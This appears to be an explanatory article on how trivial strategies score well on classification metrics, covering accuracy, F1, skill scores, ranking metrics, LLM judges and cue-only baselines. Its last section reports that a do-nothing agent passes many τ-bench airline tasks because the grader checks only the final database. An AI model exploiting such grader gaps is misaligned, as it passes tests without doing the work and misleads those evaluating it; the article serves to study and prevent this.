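# Base-rate exploitation in classification metrics: how trivial strategies score well, and how to stop them

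## Base rates, scores and trivial strategies

Base-rate exploitation means scoring well on a classification test because one label is common, without telling the items apart. A classifier is anything that assigns labels to items, such as a weather office that forecasts storm or no storm, a blood test, or a language model that reads chat logs and looks for abuse. The base rate of a label is the share of items in the test set that truly have that label. We write π for the base rate of the positive label, which is the one the classifier has to find. A label is dominant if it is so common that a system can give it to every item and still do well on several standard metrics. Meteorologists ran into this problem with tornado forecasts in 1884, and people who build AI benchmarks still run into it.

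Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts of conversations between users and a chatbot contain a violation of the provider's policy, so the base rate π is 0.05. A program that always answers "no violation" is 95% accurate but finds none of the violations. This is usually called the accuracy paradox, and *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) gives the same arithmetic under that name. The paradox does the most harm when nobody states the base rate. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) points out that an accuracy of 97% may seem respectable on data where always predicting the common class would reach 99%.

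### The two-by-two table

Now suppose a detector actually reads the transcripts. It correctly flags 40 of the 50 violations and wrongly flags 95 clean conversations, for a total of 135 flags. Every answer falls into one of four cells. Forecasters call them hits (true positives in machine learning), misses (false negatives), false alarms (false positives) and correct rejections (true negatives).

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
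|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 40 hits | 95 false alarms | 135 |
| Detector does not flag it | 10 misses | 855 correct rejections | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

All the standard metrics for yes-or-no answers come from these four counts.

| Metric | Definition | The detector's value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct rejections) / all items | 895/1,000 = 0.895 |
| Recall, or sensitivity | hits / (hits + misses) | 40/50 = 0.80 |
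| Specificity | correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms) | 855/950 = 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) | 95/950 = 0.10 |
| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 40/135 = 0.30 |
| F1 | 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) | 80/185 = 0.43 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.85 |
| Youden's J | recall + specificity − 1 | 0.70 |

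The detector found 40 violations, but its accuracy is lower than that of the program that found none. This is because accuracy includes correct rejections, the bottom right cell of the table. Correct rejections dominate the table when events are rare, as NOAA's *Forecast Verification Glossary* notes. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, excludes them.

People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the false-alarm *ratio*, which forecasters also use. The rate divides the 95 false alarms by the number of clean transcripts, which gives 0.10. The ratio divides the same 95 by the total number of flags, 135, which gives 0.70.

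Recall and specificity each look at one class only, so they stay put when the mix of classes changes. Precision does not. Written with the base rate, it is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

On a test set with 500 violations and 500 clean transcripts, the same detector, with the same error rates within each class, would get 400 hits and 50 false alarms. Precision would rise from 0.30 to 0.89 and F1 from 0.43 to 0.84, while accuracy would drop to 0.85. Balanced accuracy and J would stay the same. When two test sets have different base rates, a comparison of F1 scores therefore reflects differences between the test sets as well as between the systems.

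In *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), Collot, Fraser and colleagues describe a real dataset with a similar composition. It contains 1,000 labelled responses from language models, 8.3% of which violate a policy. They had to choose between two judges, which are classifiers that label the output of other models. Judge A had a recall of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85; Judge B had 0.57 and 0.92. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, while A scores higher on balanced accuracy and J. Collot and colleagues prefer A because they want to compare how often different models misbehave, and the measured difference between two models' violation rates equals the true difference times J. With the detector above, whose J is 0.70, a true gap of ten percentage points would be measured as seven. They do not mention that a judge that never flagged anything would have been right on 91.7% of their set, which is more accurate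 than either A (0.85) or B (0.90).

### Measures of ranking

Many classifiers give each item a suspicion score and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. Each threshold produces its own two-by-two table. Two common metrics don't require a threshold because they measure how well the classifier ranks the items.

ROC AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) defines it equivalently, and more simply, as the probability that a randomly drawn positive item outranks a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. Average precision estimates the area under the precision-recall curve. It is calculated by measuring the precision from the top of the ranked list down to each positive item, then averaging those values. The formula is Σ (rₖ − rₖ₋₁) pₖ,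 where rₖ and pₖ are recall and precision at the k-th step down the list.

ROC AUC and average precision can differ widely on the same list. Suppose a classifier ranks 50 clean transcripts first, then all 50 violations, then the remaining 900 clean transcripts. Each violation outranks 900 of the 950 clean transcripts, so ROC AUC is 0.95, but average precision is only 0.31. A reviewer with time for 50 transcripts would open the top 50 and find no violations. A random order would give a ROC AUC of about 0.5 and an average precision of about 0.05, which is the base rate here, as *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) notes for the precision-recall area.

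*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the common claim that average precision is the better metric for rare events. The paper considers the smallest possible repair to a ranking, which is to swap a positive item with the negative item directly above it. Every such swap raises ROC AUC by the same amount (one part in 47,500 for the set of transcripts), but it raises average precision more when it happens near the top of the list. The choice between the metrics therefore depends on whether mistakes near the top matter more to the user, and rarity alone is not enough reason to prefer average precision. Those mistakes clearly do matter more to the reviewer with time for 50 transcripts. For someone who must not miss the violations at the bottom of the list, average precision gives too much weight to the top.

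McDermott and colleagues also ran simulations with two groups of items, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%. Selecting rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve mostly improved the order within the 5% group, and in one version of the experiment the order within the 1% group got worse. Selecting by ROC AUC improved the order within both groups.

### Trivial strategies

A trivial strategy is a rule that earns a score without doing the task. In the strict sense, the rule ignores the input. In *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023), Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues define a classifier as input-independent if its answers have the same probability distribution whatever items it receives. Giving every item the same label meets this definition, and so does labeling each item by tossing a coin, whether fair or biased.

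A fixed list of 1,000 answers that happens to match the true labels scores 100% while ignoring its input. Pries and colleagues compare it to a broken clock, which shows the right time twice a day. To cancel out this luck, they average each strategy's score over every possible order of the items. They prove that, on this average, no input-independent strategy beats the Dutch Draw. This strategy flags a set number of items at random, with the number chosen to give the best expected score on the metric in use. Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, who introduced the method in *The Dutch Draw* (2022), found that for most metrics the best choice is to flag everything or nothing, give or take one item. In practice, the baseline to beat is therefore usually a constant answer, though its score varies considerably between metrics. The proof depends on averaging over orders, so where the order carries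 information, as in a record of events over time, a fixed guess about position can do better than chance.

In a weaker sense, a strategy is also trivial if it uses only one surface cue. If the cue is whether a transcript contains a web link, the rule can flag all transcripts with a link or all those without one, but it must treat any two transcripts that agree on the cue alike, however different the conversations are. The cue-only baseline for a cue is the best score that any such rule can reach. It is at least as high as the score of the better constant answer, because a rule can ignore its cue. A well-known example from weather forecasting is persistence, the forecast that tomorrow will be like today, which requires one observation and no knowledge of meteorology.

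The weaker definition is harder to apply than the strict one, because whether a cue is "surface" depends on what the test is for, while whether a rule ignores its input is a matter of fact. The sender's address is a reasonable cue for a spam filter, but would be a poor one to rely on in a test of whether a model understands the text of an email. An evaluator who reports a cue-only baseline therefore has to say which cue it uses and why using that cue does not count as doing the task.

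### Score and skill

The accuracy of 0.895 is a score. Skill is how far a score exceeds that of the best trivial strategy on the same data. The word comes from meteorology, and *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, measures it as

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score),

so that 1 is perfection and 0 means no improvement on the reference. Forecasters usually take persistence or the long-run average as the reference. Some skill scores take random chance instead, and the site warns that chance is usually not the best forecast to compare with. That matters for rare events. In the set of transcripts, a rule that flags 5% of items at random is right 90.5% of the time, and the constant answer is right 95% of the time, so a system could beat chance comfortably and still lose to a program that never looks at anything.

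The detector's skill measured by accuracy is (0.895 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = −1.1. Its skill measured by balanced accuracy is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70, where 0.5 is the expected score of every input-independent strategy. This second figure equals Youden's J, which is therefore already a skill score.

The same detector is thus much worse than useless on one metric and quite good on the other. Both figures are correct. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and the detector made 95 false alarms to gain 40 hits. In J, one miss weighs as much as 19 false alarms, because there are 19 clean transcripts for every violation. *Forecast verification* criticizes J as "unduly weighted" toward recall when events are rare, while Collot and colleagues recommend it for such sets. I don't expect statistics alone to settle the dispute, since the right weighting of the two errors depends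 on how much harm each one does.

### Clustered truth

So far we have counted the 50 violations as 50 separate events. Suppose instead that 45 of them come from a single user who tried the same trick on the chatbot 45 times in one campaign, and that the other five are unrelated to the campaign and to one another. A row is one scored item, and a case is one distinct underlying event, which may appear as many rows. The set then has 50 positive rows but only six cases. This is an example of clustered truth, in which true events or labelled items are not independent because they are bunched in time, in place or in families of near-copies.

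The two-by-two table does not show this. The detector's 40 hits could all come from the campaign, which would mean it found one case of six, or they could be 35 campaign transcripts and all five of the others, which would mean it found all six. Recall is 0.80 either way. The usual margin of error does not help, because it assumes that the rows are independent. For a recall of 0.80 on 50 independent items, it would be about plus or minus 11 percentage points, yet a detector that failed to recognise the campaign's trick could not score above 0.10, even if it caught all the others.

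Clustering also makes surface cues more useful for classification. If all 45 campaign transcripts open with the same pasted sentence, and no other transcript does, a rule that searches for that sentence reaches a recall of 0.90, a precision of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99.5%. The same rule would not catch the next user with a different trick. *Forecast verification* warns of a related problem in pooled weather data, where the results lean toward the most common conditions in the sample.

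All of this can happen without test answers leaking into a system's training data, which is a separate fault. The campaign can inflate recall even for a system that was not trained on any of these transcripts. The base-rate fallacy is also a separate problem, an error of human judgement in which people overlook how rare something is. For example, they might take each of the detector's 135 flags for a near-certain violation, when only 40 of them are violations.

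## How each metric scores a constant answer

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he stated for each district whether conditions over the next 8 or 16 hours would be favourable for tornadoes. In July he reported that more than 95% of his forecasts from March to May had been correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gathers his monthly figures into one table.

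| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecasts a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecasts no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803 (96.6%). Two months later, G. K. Gilbert of the US Geological Survey pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times (98.2%), without "any study of the meteorological record".

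The reason is in the top row. If Finley had changed all 100 of his tornado forecasts to "no tornado", he would have lost 28 correct answers and gained 72. When fewer than half of a classifier's flags are right, it is less accurate than a program that flags nothing. Finley beat the constant answer once, in his eight-hour forecasts for May. He predicted ten tornadoes, and eight of them came. Overall, he was right 550 times out of 558, while the constant answer would have been right 544 times. In March, only 6 of his 43 tornado forecasts came true.

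### The replies to Finley

Gilbert proposed leaving out the correct rejections. His "ratio of verification" is hits / (hits + false alarms + misses). Finley scores 28/123 = 0.228, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores 0. If the ratio is v, then F1 is 2v/(1 + v), which increases with v, so the two metrics always rank forecasters in the same order. Finley's F1 is 0.371.

Gilbert was not satisfied with this ratio because its size depends on how common the event is. For the forecasts of "no tornado", it is 0.966. He therefore subtracted the hits that a random forecaster would get. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so 100 warnings scattered at random would hit about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 of them. Subtracting 1.8 from both the numerator and the denominator gives Finley a score of 26.2/121.2 = 0.216. This score is the same whichever of the two labels counts as the event.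 Gilbert described the new numerator as a product of "skill in inference", which may be the first use of "skill" in this sense.

The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce replied in November 1884 with a different idea. He imagined a forecaster who is infallible for a certain share of the forecasts and guesses at random for the rest, and took the infallible share as the score. For Finley's table the share is

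28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

If an oracle made 52% of the forecasts and a guesser who calls a tornado about 5% of the time made the rest, they would on average produce Finley's table. Peirce's score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, the same quantity as Youden's J, which came 66 years later.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle contributed two measures. Murphy shows that the one Doolittle published in 1885 equals Peirce's score multiplied by the same score with forecasts and outcomes swapped. A tornado followed 28.0% of Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.9% of his other forecasts, so the swapped score is 0.271. The product is 0.523 × 0.271 = 0.142, and its square root, 0.377, is now called the Matthews correlation in machine learning.

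In 1888 Doolittle corrected plain accuracy for chance. Random forecasts with the same number of warnings would have been right 94.7% of the time, so Finley's score is (96.6 − 94.7)/(100 − 94.7), or 0.355 from the unrounded figures. Meteorologists call this formula the Heidke skill score, and it gives the same value as Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two annotators. Doolittle himself wrote that it was "not maintained that it has any scientific value". He thought that averaging successes over two such different kinds of forecast was worthless, and that removing chance from the average only made this harder to see.

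| Score | Modern name | Finley | Never a tornado | Always a tornado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's percentage | Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Gilbert's ratio of verification | Threat score, critical success index | 0.228 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Gilbert's ratio of success | Gilbert skill score, equitable threat score | 0.216 | 0 | 0 |
| Peirce | Youden's J, true skill statistic | 0.523 | 0 | 0 |
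| Doolittle, 1885 | Square of the Matthews correlation | 0.142 | undefined | undefined |
| Doolittle, 1888 | Heidke skill score, Cohen's kappa | 0.355 | 0 | 0 |

Finley did better than guessing on all four chance-corrected scores, but his results range from 0.14 to 0.52. Each score divides the same quantity (hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses), or its square, by a different total, so all four give 0 for guessing and have a maximum of 1, but the values in between aren't comparable. A reader who sees "skill 0.36" has to know which formula produced it.

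Another critic, H. Allen Hazen, questioned the counts themselves in *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, written in 1885 and published in 1887. He complained that a tornado five miles outside the district Finley had named counted twice against him, as a false alarm in one district and a miss in the next. For Finley's forecasts of June 1885, Gilbert's first ratio was 8/53, or 15%. Hazen gave partial credit for tornadoes near the district, counted hurricanes and other destructive storms with less weight, and got 49%. His complaint was fair, but the higher figure is no evidence of more skill, because partial credit for near misses helps a random forecaster too, and Hazen never calculated what a random forecaster would score under his weights.

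### The best score without looking

The 1884 replies compare Finley with a forecaster who guesses at random but issues as many warnings as he did. The Dutch Draw baseline is a stricter comparison because it lets the guesser choose the number of warnings that gives the best score on the metric. A few lines of algebra give its value.

Take a test set with base rate π and flag a fraction q of the items at random. On average the flags catch the fraction q of the positive items and the same fraction q of the negative ones. As shares of the whole set, the four cells are then

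| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | qπ | q(1 − π) |
| Not flagged | (1 − q)π | (1 − q)(1 − π) |

Accuracy is the sum of the correct cells, qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π), which rearranges to (1 − π) + q(2π − 1). This is linear in q, so it reaches its maximum at q = 0 or q = 1. If π is below one half, flagging nothing is best and gives an accuracy of 1 − π. If π is above one half, flagging everything is best and gives an accuracy of π. The baseline is therefore max(π, 1 − π).

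F1 is twice the hits divided by the sum of flags and positive items. If a share q of items is flagged at random and a share π is positive, the expected F1 is 2qπ/(q + π). Its slope in q, 2π²/(q + π)², is always above zero, so every additional random flag raises the expected F1. The best choice is therefore to flag everything, which scores 2π/(1 + π). These expected values are exact because van de Bijl and colleagues fix the number of flags in advance instead of flagging each item with probability q, so the denominator of F1 is known and only the hits vary.

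| Base rate π | Best accuracy | How to get it | Best F1 | How to get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | flag nothing | 0.04 | flag everything |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | any fraction | 0.67 | flag everything |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | flag everything | 0.95 | flag everything |

F1 protects against a dominant negative label but not a dominant positive one. At a base rate of 2%, the best trivial strategy, flagging everything, scores only 0.04. At a base rate of 90%, it scores 0.95, higher than its accuracy, and even on a balanced set it scores 0.67. Versions of F1 that put more weight on recall score it higher still. F2, which treats recall as twice as important as precision, gives it 0.83 on a balanced set.

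An evaluator can raise F1 by choosing which label to call positive. On the transcripts, the detector has an F1 of 0.43 and the program that flags nothing has 0. If "clean" becomes the positive label, the detector's F1 rises to 0.942, but the program that flags nothing scores higher, at 0.974.

Ordinary models can score below this baseline, as well as artificial ones. Van de Bijl and colleagues ran five standard learning algorithms with default settings on a public dataset of 303 patients, 139 of whom had heart disease. Calling everyone ill gives an F1 of 0.63. Two of the algorithms, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method, scored lower. The test set held only about 30 patients, so the result is weak evidence about the two algorithms in general, but reporting their F1 without the baseline would have hidden that they did worse than a constant answer.

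### Trivial scores by metric

The same four cells determine a constant answer's score on the other metrics. For the two ranking metrics, a constant answer means giving every item the same suspicion score.

| Metric | Flag nothing | Flag everything | Flag a random fraction q | Undefined when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 − π | π | (1 − π) + q(2π − 1) | never |
| Recall | 0 | 1 | q | no positive items |
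| Precision | undefined | π | π | nothing flagged |
| F1 | 0 | 2π/(1 + π) | 2qπ/(q + π) | no positive items and no flags |
| Macro F1 | (1 − π)/(2 − π) | π/(1 + π) | at most 0.5, at q = π | true labels and answers all the same |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | one class missing |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0 | one class missing |
| Matthews correlation | undefined | undefined | 0 | one class missing, or a constant answer |
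| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0 | true labels and answers all the same |
| ROC AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 for a random order | one class missing |
| Average precision | π | π | about π for a random order | no positive items |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so it doesn't depend on which label counts as positive. A constant answer scores 0 on the label it never gives. Under random flagging, the expected macro F1 is qπ/(q + π) + (1 − q)(1 − π)/(2 − q − π), which is highest when the guesser flags as many items as there are positives (q = π). The two F1 scores are then π and 1 − π, and their average is 0.5 at every base rate. When one label dominates, always giving that label scores close to 0.5. For example, flagging nothing scores 0.495 at π = 0.02. On the transcripts, the silent program has a macro F1 of 0.49 and the detector 0.69.

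Macro F1 is thus an exception to the rule that the best trivial strategy is a constant answer. Van de Bijl and colleagues found another exception, the geometric mean of recall and specificity, which is 0 for both constant answers. In a set of ten items with nine positives, the best blind strategy for that metric is to flag three items at random.

The values in the table are averages, so a lucky random run will score higher, and someone who reports only the best of many random runs can get a much higher score. The values also hold only for strategies that ignore the input. A rule that predicts from an item's group alone can score above 0.5 on balanced accuracy, unless the evaluator computes balanced accuracy within each group.

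The last column matters most when evaluators compute a score on many small sets and average the results. Suppose an evaluator computes F1 separately for each of ten users, nine of whom never broke the policy. A program that flags nothing has an F1 of 0/0 for those nine. If the evaluator enters 1 because there was nothing to find, the program averages 0.9. Pries and colleagues give undefined cases the metric's worst value, so that no strategy gains by making its score undefined. A constant answer would then get −1 on the Matthews correlation, instead of the conventional 0, which puts it level with random guessing. But their rule would also give a perfect detector an F1 of 0 for each of the nine users. Adding up the counts of all ten users before computing F1 avoids both problems.

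### What the corrected scores do to over-warning

Balanced accuracy, J, kappa and the Matthews correlation all deny credit to constant answers. That does not make them interchangeable, as a closer look at Peirce's score shows. Suppose Finley had considered issuing one more warning, in a district where he put the chance of a tornado at p. Whether that warning would have raised his expected score depends on the metric:

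| Score | One more warning raises it if | For Finley |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | p is above one half | 50% |
| F1 | p is above half the present F1 | 18.5% |
| Peirce's score, J | p is above the base rate | 1.8% |

On Peirce's score, a hit adds 1/51 and a false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so one hit offsets 53 false alarms. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by an Australian weather research centre, explains that when events are rare, correct rejections far outnumber everything else in the table and the score tends toward the hit rate. Finley's score of 0.523 is close to his hit rate of 0.549.

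If Finley had issued 500 more warnings and caught 15 of the 23 tornadoes he missed, only 3% of the new warnings would have been right, and 93% of all his warnings would have been false alarms.

| Score | Finley's forecasts | With 500 more warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Peirce's score, J | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.10 |
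| Gilbert's ratio of success | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Peirce's score goes up and every other score in the table goes down. The rise is justified if a missed tornado really does 54 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the number 54 comes from the weather in the spring of 1884, not from an estimate of harm. Army General William B. Hazen ordered an end to tornado forecasting in 1887 because he believed a prediction would eventually cause more harm than the tornado itself, according to *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, a history by the US National Weather Service (NWS). An evaluator who has a view on the relative harm can put it into the score directly by giving each kind of error a weight.

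Kappa and the Matthews correlation fall as false alarms accumulate, but this makes them depend on the base rate. The transcript detector has a J of 0.70 on any mix of classes, while its kappa is 0.70 when half the transcripts contain a violation, 0.39 when 5% do and 0.06 when 0.5% do. With fixed error rates, the number of false alarms per hit grows as events become rarer, so no measure can both reflect this increase and stay constant when the base rate changes.

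### ROC AUC against the precision-recall area

The same conflict underlies a long dispute over ranking metrics, because the area under the precision-recall curve changes with the base rate and ROC AUC does not. Many papers on rare events prefer the precision-recall area, often citing *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015).

In Saito and Rehmsmeier's opening example, a classifier with a recall and a specificity of 0.6 sorts 20 items. Its precision is 0.6 if 10 of the items are positive, but 0.33 if only 5 are. Accuracy, recall and specificity are 0.6 in both cases, so the classifier occupies the same point on an ROC plot. Readers see a good specificity and expect most positive predictions to be correct, which is a mistake when negatives are plentiful. A precision-recall plot shows directly what share of positive predictions will be correct.

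Their argument concerns what readers take away from a plot. They acknowledge that each point on an ROC curve corresponds to exactly one point on the precision-recall curve for the same data, so anyone who knows the base rate can convert one into the other. They also assume that the test data ideally match the class mix of the population where people will use the classifier. If an evaluator has added positive items to the test set, which is common when events are rare, the plot shows higher precision than the classifier will have in actual use.

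The two areas are a different matter, because an average over the whole curve has to weight its parts somehow. McDermott and colleagues derive the weights. Take each positive item in turn, set the threshold at its score, and look at the negatives above it. Their first theorem then amounts to

ROC AUC = 1 − average false-alarm rate

precision-recall area = 1 − average false-alarm ratio.

Near the top of the list, few items are flagged, so each false alarm there greatly increases the share of flags that are false. It raises the false positive rate by the same amount as a false alarm anywhere else in the list, because that rate is the share of all negatives that are flagged.

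The gap between ROC AUC and average precision widens as events get rarer. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare events, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for preferring the area under the precision-recall curve, and one of its datasets records credit card transactions of which 0.17% are fraudulent. Consider 100,000 such transactions with 170 frauds, and a model that ranks 170 honest transactions first and all the frauds directly after them. An investigator who opens the top 170 cases finds no fraud, yet ROC AUC is 0.998, while average precision is 0.31. The same pattern in the transcripts, at a base rate of 5%, gave the same average precision but a ROC AUC of 0.95. The critics of ROC AUC are right that it comes out higher where events are rarer, even though the top of the list is equally useless in both cases.

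It doesn't follow that the precision-recall area is the right metric for rare events. McDermott and colleagues tie the choice to the use of the ranking:

- If nobody knows yet how people will use the model, there is no reason to value one correction of the ranking above another, and ROC AUC treats them all alike.
- If misses cost more than false alarms, the metric should favour corrections low in the list, where the overlooked positives are. The precision-recall area does the reverse.
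- If several groups must each get a fair share of a limited resource, mistakes near the top matter within each group, and a single area over the whole population can neglect the group with the lower base rate.
- If false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not at issue, the precision-recall area fits.

Their evidence for the effect on groups is stronger in simulation than in practice. They trained models on four public datasets, with sex and race as the groups, and checked whether selecting models by the precision-recall area favoured the group with the higher base rate more than selecting by ROC AUC did. It did when the groups' base rates were far apart, but the results were mixed when the rates were close. They also used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that the precision-recall area is better under imbalance. They report that writers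 often make this claim without a citation or attribute it to papers that never argued it.

Medical statisticians take a similar view in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which states that the precision-recall area tends to be lower under imbalance because it measures something else, and that ROC AUC does not overestimate anything. It also warns against inferring how much errors matter from how rare a class is. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both metrics because its users need the highest possible recall while keeping the share of false flags below a limit. ROC AUC sets no such limit, and the precision-recall area addresses the reverse problem of finding the lowest share of false flags at a given recall.

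The practical difference for trivial strategies is that average precision cannot be interpreted without the base rate. An average precision of 0.31 is about six times the random level for the transcripts and about 180 times for the card transactions, yet the reviewer's first page contains no positives in either case. An evaluator who expects people to read only the top of the list can report precision at that depth, measured at the base rate they will face, instead of either area under the curve.

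### Choosing a language model as judge

In December 2025, Collot and colleagues argued that developers should use balanced accuracy to choose among language models that serve as judges. They want a metric that doesn't change with the base rate of the labelled set, doesn't depend on which label counts as positive, and reflects errors on both classes. Precision and F1 fail the first two criteria and macro F1 fails the first, while J and balanced accuracy meet all three. Their main argument is that the difference a judge measures between two models equals the true difference multiplied by J, so a judge with a higher J preserves more of that difference.

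One of their two real comparisons, with 8.3% violations, has already come up. In the other, 20% of 1,000 responses are positive.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Specificity | 0.975 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| J | 0.225 | 0.20 |

Collot and colleagues call A the better judge. Neither is much better than a judge that never flags anything, which would have an accuracy of 0.80. The preference for A is also open to doubt on their own terms. An evaluator's ability to detect a difference between two models depends on both the strength of the signal and the sampling noise, and J measures only the signal. The noise in a measured violation rate y is proportional to √(y(1 − y)). Judge A flags 7% of these responses and B flags 4%, so A's rate is noisier. Dividing J by this noise gives 0.88 for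 A and 1.02 for B. To detect the same small difference between two models that misbehave about 20% of the time, an evaluator would need about a third more responses with A than with B. In the comparison at 8.3%, where A's J is 0.61 and B's is 0.49, the same calculation gives nearly equal values of 1.55 and 1.53.

Their simulation does include sampling noise, and balanced accuracy performs best in it. In each of 100,000 scenarios, they drew three judges with random error rates and five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one whose measurements ordered the most pairs of models correctly. They then used each metric to pick a judge, using a separate labelled set.

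| Metric used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

A random pick would find the best of three judges about a third of the time. When the researchers cut the share of violations in the labelled set from 30–70% to 0.5–5%, the loss from choosing a judge by accuracy more than doubled, and accuracy became the worst of the four metrics. Beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples, adding more helped little, and the choice of metric mattered more.

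These margins probably overstate what a developer would gain. The simulation draws recall and false-alarm rate independently between 0 and 1, so half the judges are worse than guessing and tend to rank the models in reverse order. J is negative for exactly those judges, and avoiding them is easier than choosing between two decent ones. The paper also gives inconsistent sample sizes for the same results, with 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples in the main text but 2,000 of each in the appendix. Balanced accuracy's lead is plausible at either size, since it came first or tied for first in all the paper's variations. The order of the other three metrics changes between variations, and the exact percentages are less reliable.

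Collot and colleagues list several limits. A safety team may need very high recall on violations regardless of balanced accuracy. With many classes, a rare class with few or unreliable labels counts as much as a common one and can make the score unstable. Their argument also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model it labels, but other researchers have found that language models tend to favour their own output and that of related models. Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.80 on the responses of two models, but a specificity of 0.90 on the first and 0.85 on the second. If both models violate the policy 5% of the time, the measured violation rates will be 13.5% for the first and 18.3% for the second. Balanced accuracy computed on a pooled set of labelled responses does not show this difference in the judge's errors, so the developer has to compute its error rates separately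 for each model.

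## Labels that dominate within a recognisable group

Balanced accuracy and the other corrected scores give a constant answer no more credit than a random guess, but they do not protect a test against a rule that gives one answer to one kind of item and the opposite answer to another. Suppose a test asks yes-or-no questions about photographs. Half the questions ask whether an object is in the picture, and the right answer is "yes" for 90% of these. The other half ask whether two objects have the same colour, and the right answer is "no" for 90% of these. Over the whole test, half the right answers are "yes", so a constant answer scores 50%. A rule that ignores the photographs and says "yes" to every object question and "no" to every colour question scores 90%.

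When the metric is accuracy, the cue-only baseline is

cue-only accuracy = Σ P(g) × [largest P(label | g)].

The sum runs over the groups g that the cue distinguishes. P(g) is the share of items in group g, and P(label | g) is the share of that group's items with a given label. In the example, both terms are 0.5 × 0.9, so the sum is 0.90.

| Metric | Constant answer | Rule that reads only the question type |
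|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.80 |
| ROC AUC | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The rule does well on all the corrected scores because their baseline is guessing on the whole test set, where the labels are balanced. If balanced accuracy were computed separately for each question type, it would be 0.5 for both, since the rule always gives the same answer within a type.

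A cue that doesn't improve accuracy can still raise the score on another metric. Suppose half of a provider's transcripts come from registered users and half from anonymous ones, with violation rates of 5% and 40%. "No violation" is the more common label in both groups, so the cue-only accuracy is 77.5%, the same as flagging nothing. But a rule that flags every anonymous transcript has a recall of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.61, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.75. The cue-only baseline for balanced accuracy is ½ Σ max[P(g | positive), P(g | negative)], summed over the groups g, and it exceeds 0.5 whenever the groups' base rates differ. Evaluators therefore have to compute the cue-only baseline for the metric they report.

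The formula for accuracy overstates how well the cue predicts the label when groups are small. If labels are assigned by coin toss and every group has two items, the two labels agree half the time, so the dominant label's share averages 0.75 even though the cue predicts nothing. With ten items per group, it still averages 0.62. Finding each group's dominant label on one part of the data and scoring the rule on the rest corrects this.

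### Doing nothing on τ-bench

τ-bench (tau-bench) tests AI agents on customer service. The agent talks with a simulated customer, has to follow a written company policy, and uses software tools to look up and change records in a database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returns immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

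The grader compares the final database with a reference version and, on some tasks, also checks for certain text in the agent's replies. In one airline task, the customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should check whether the ticket is refundable and refuse if it is not. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged and the task requires no particular text, so an agent that never replies to the customer also passes.

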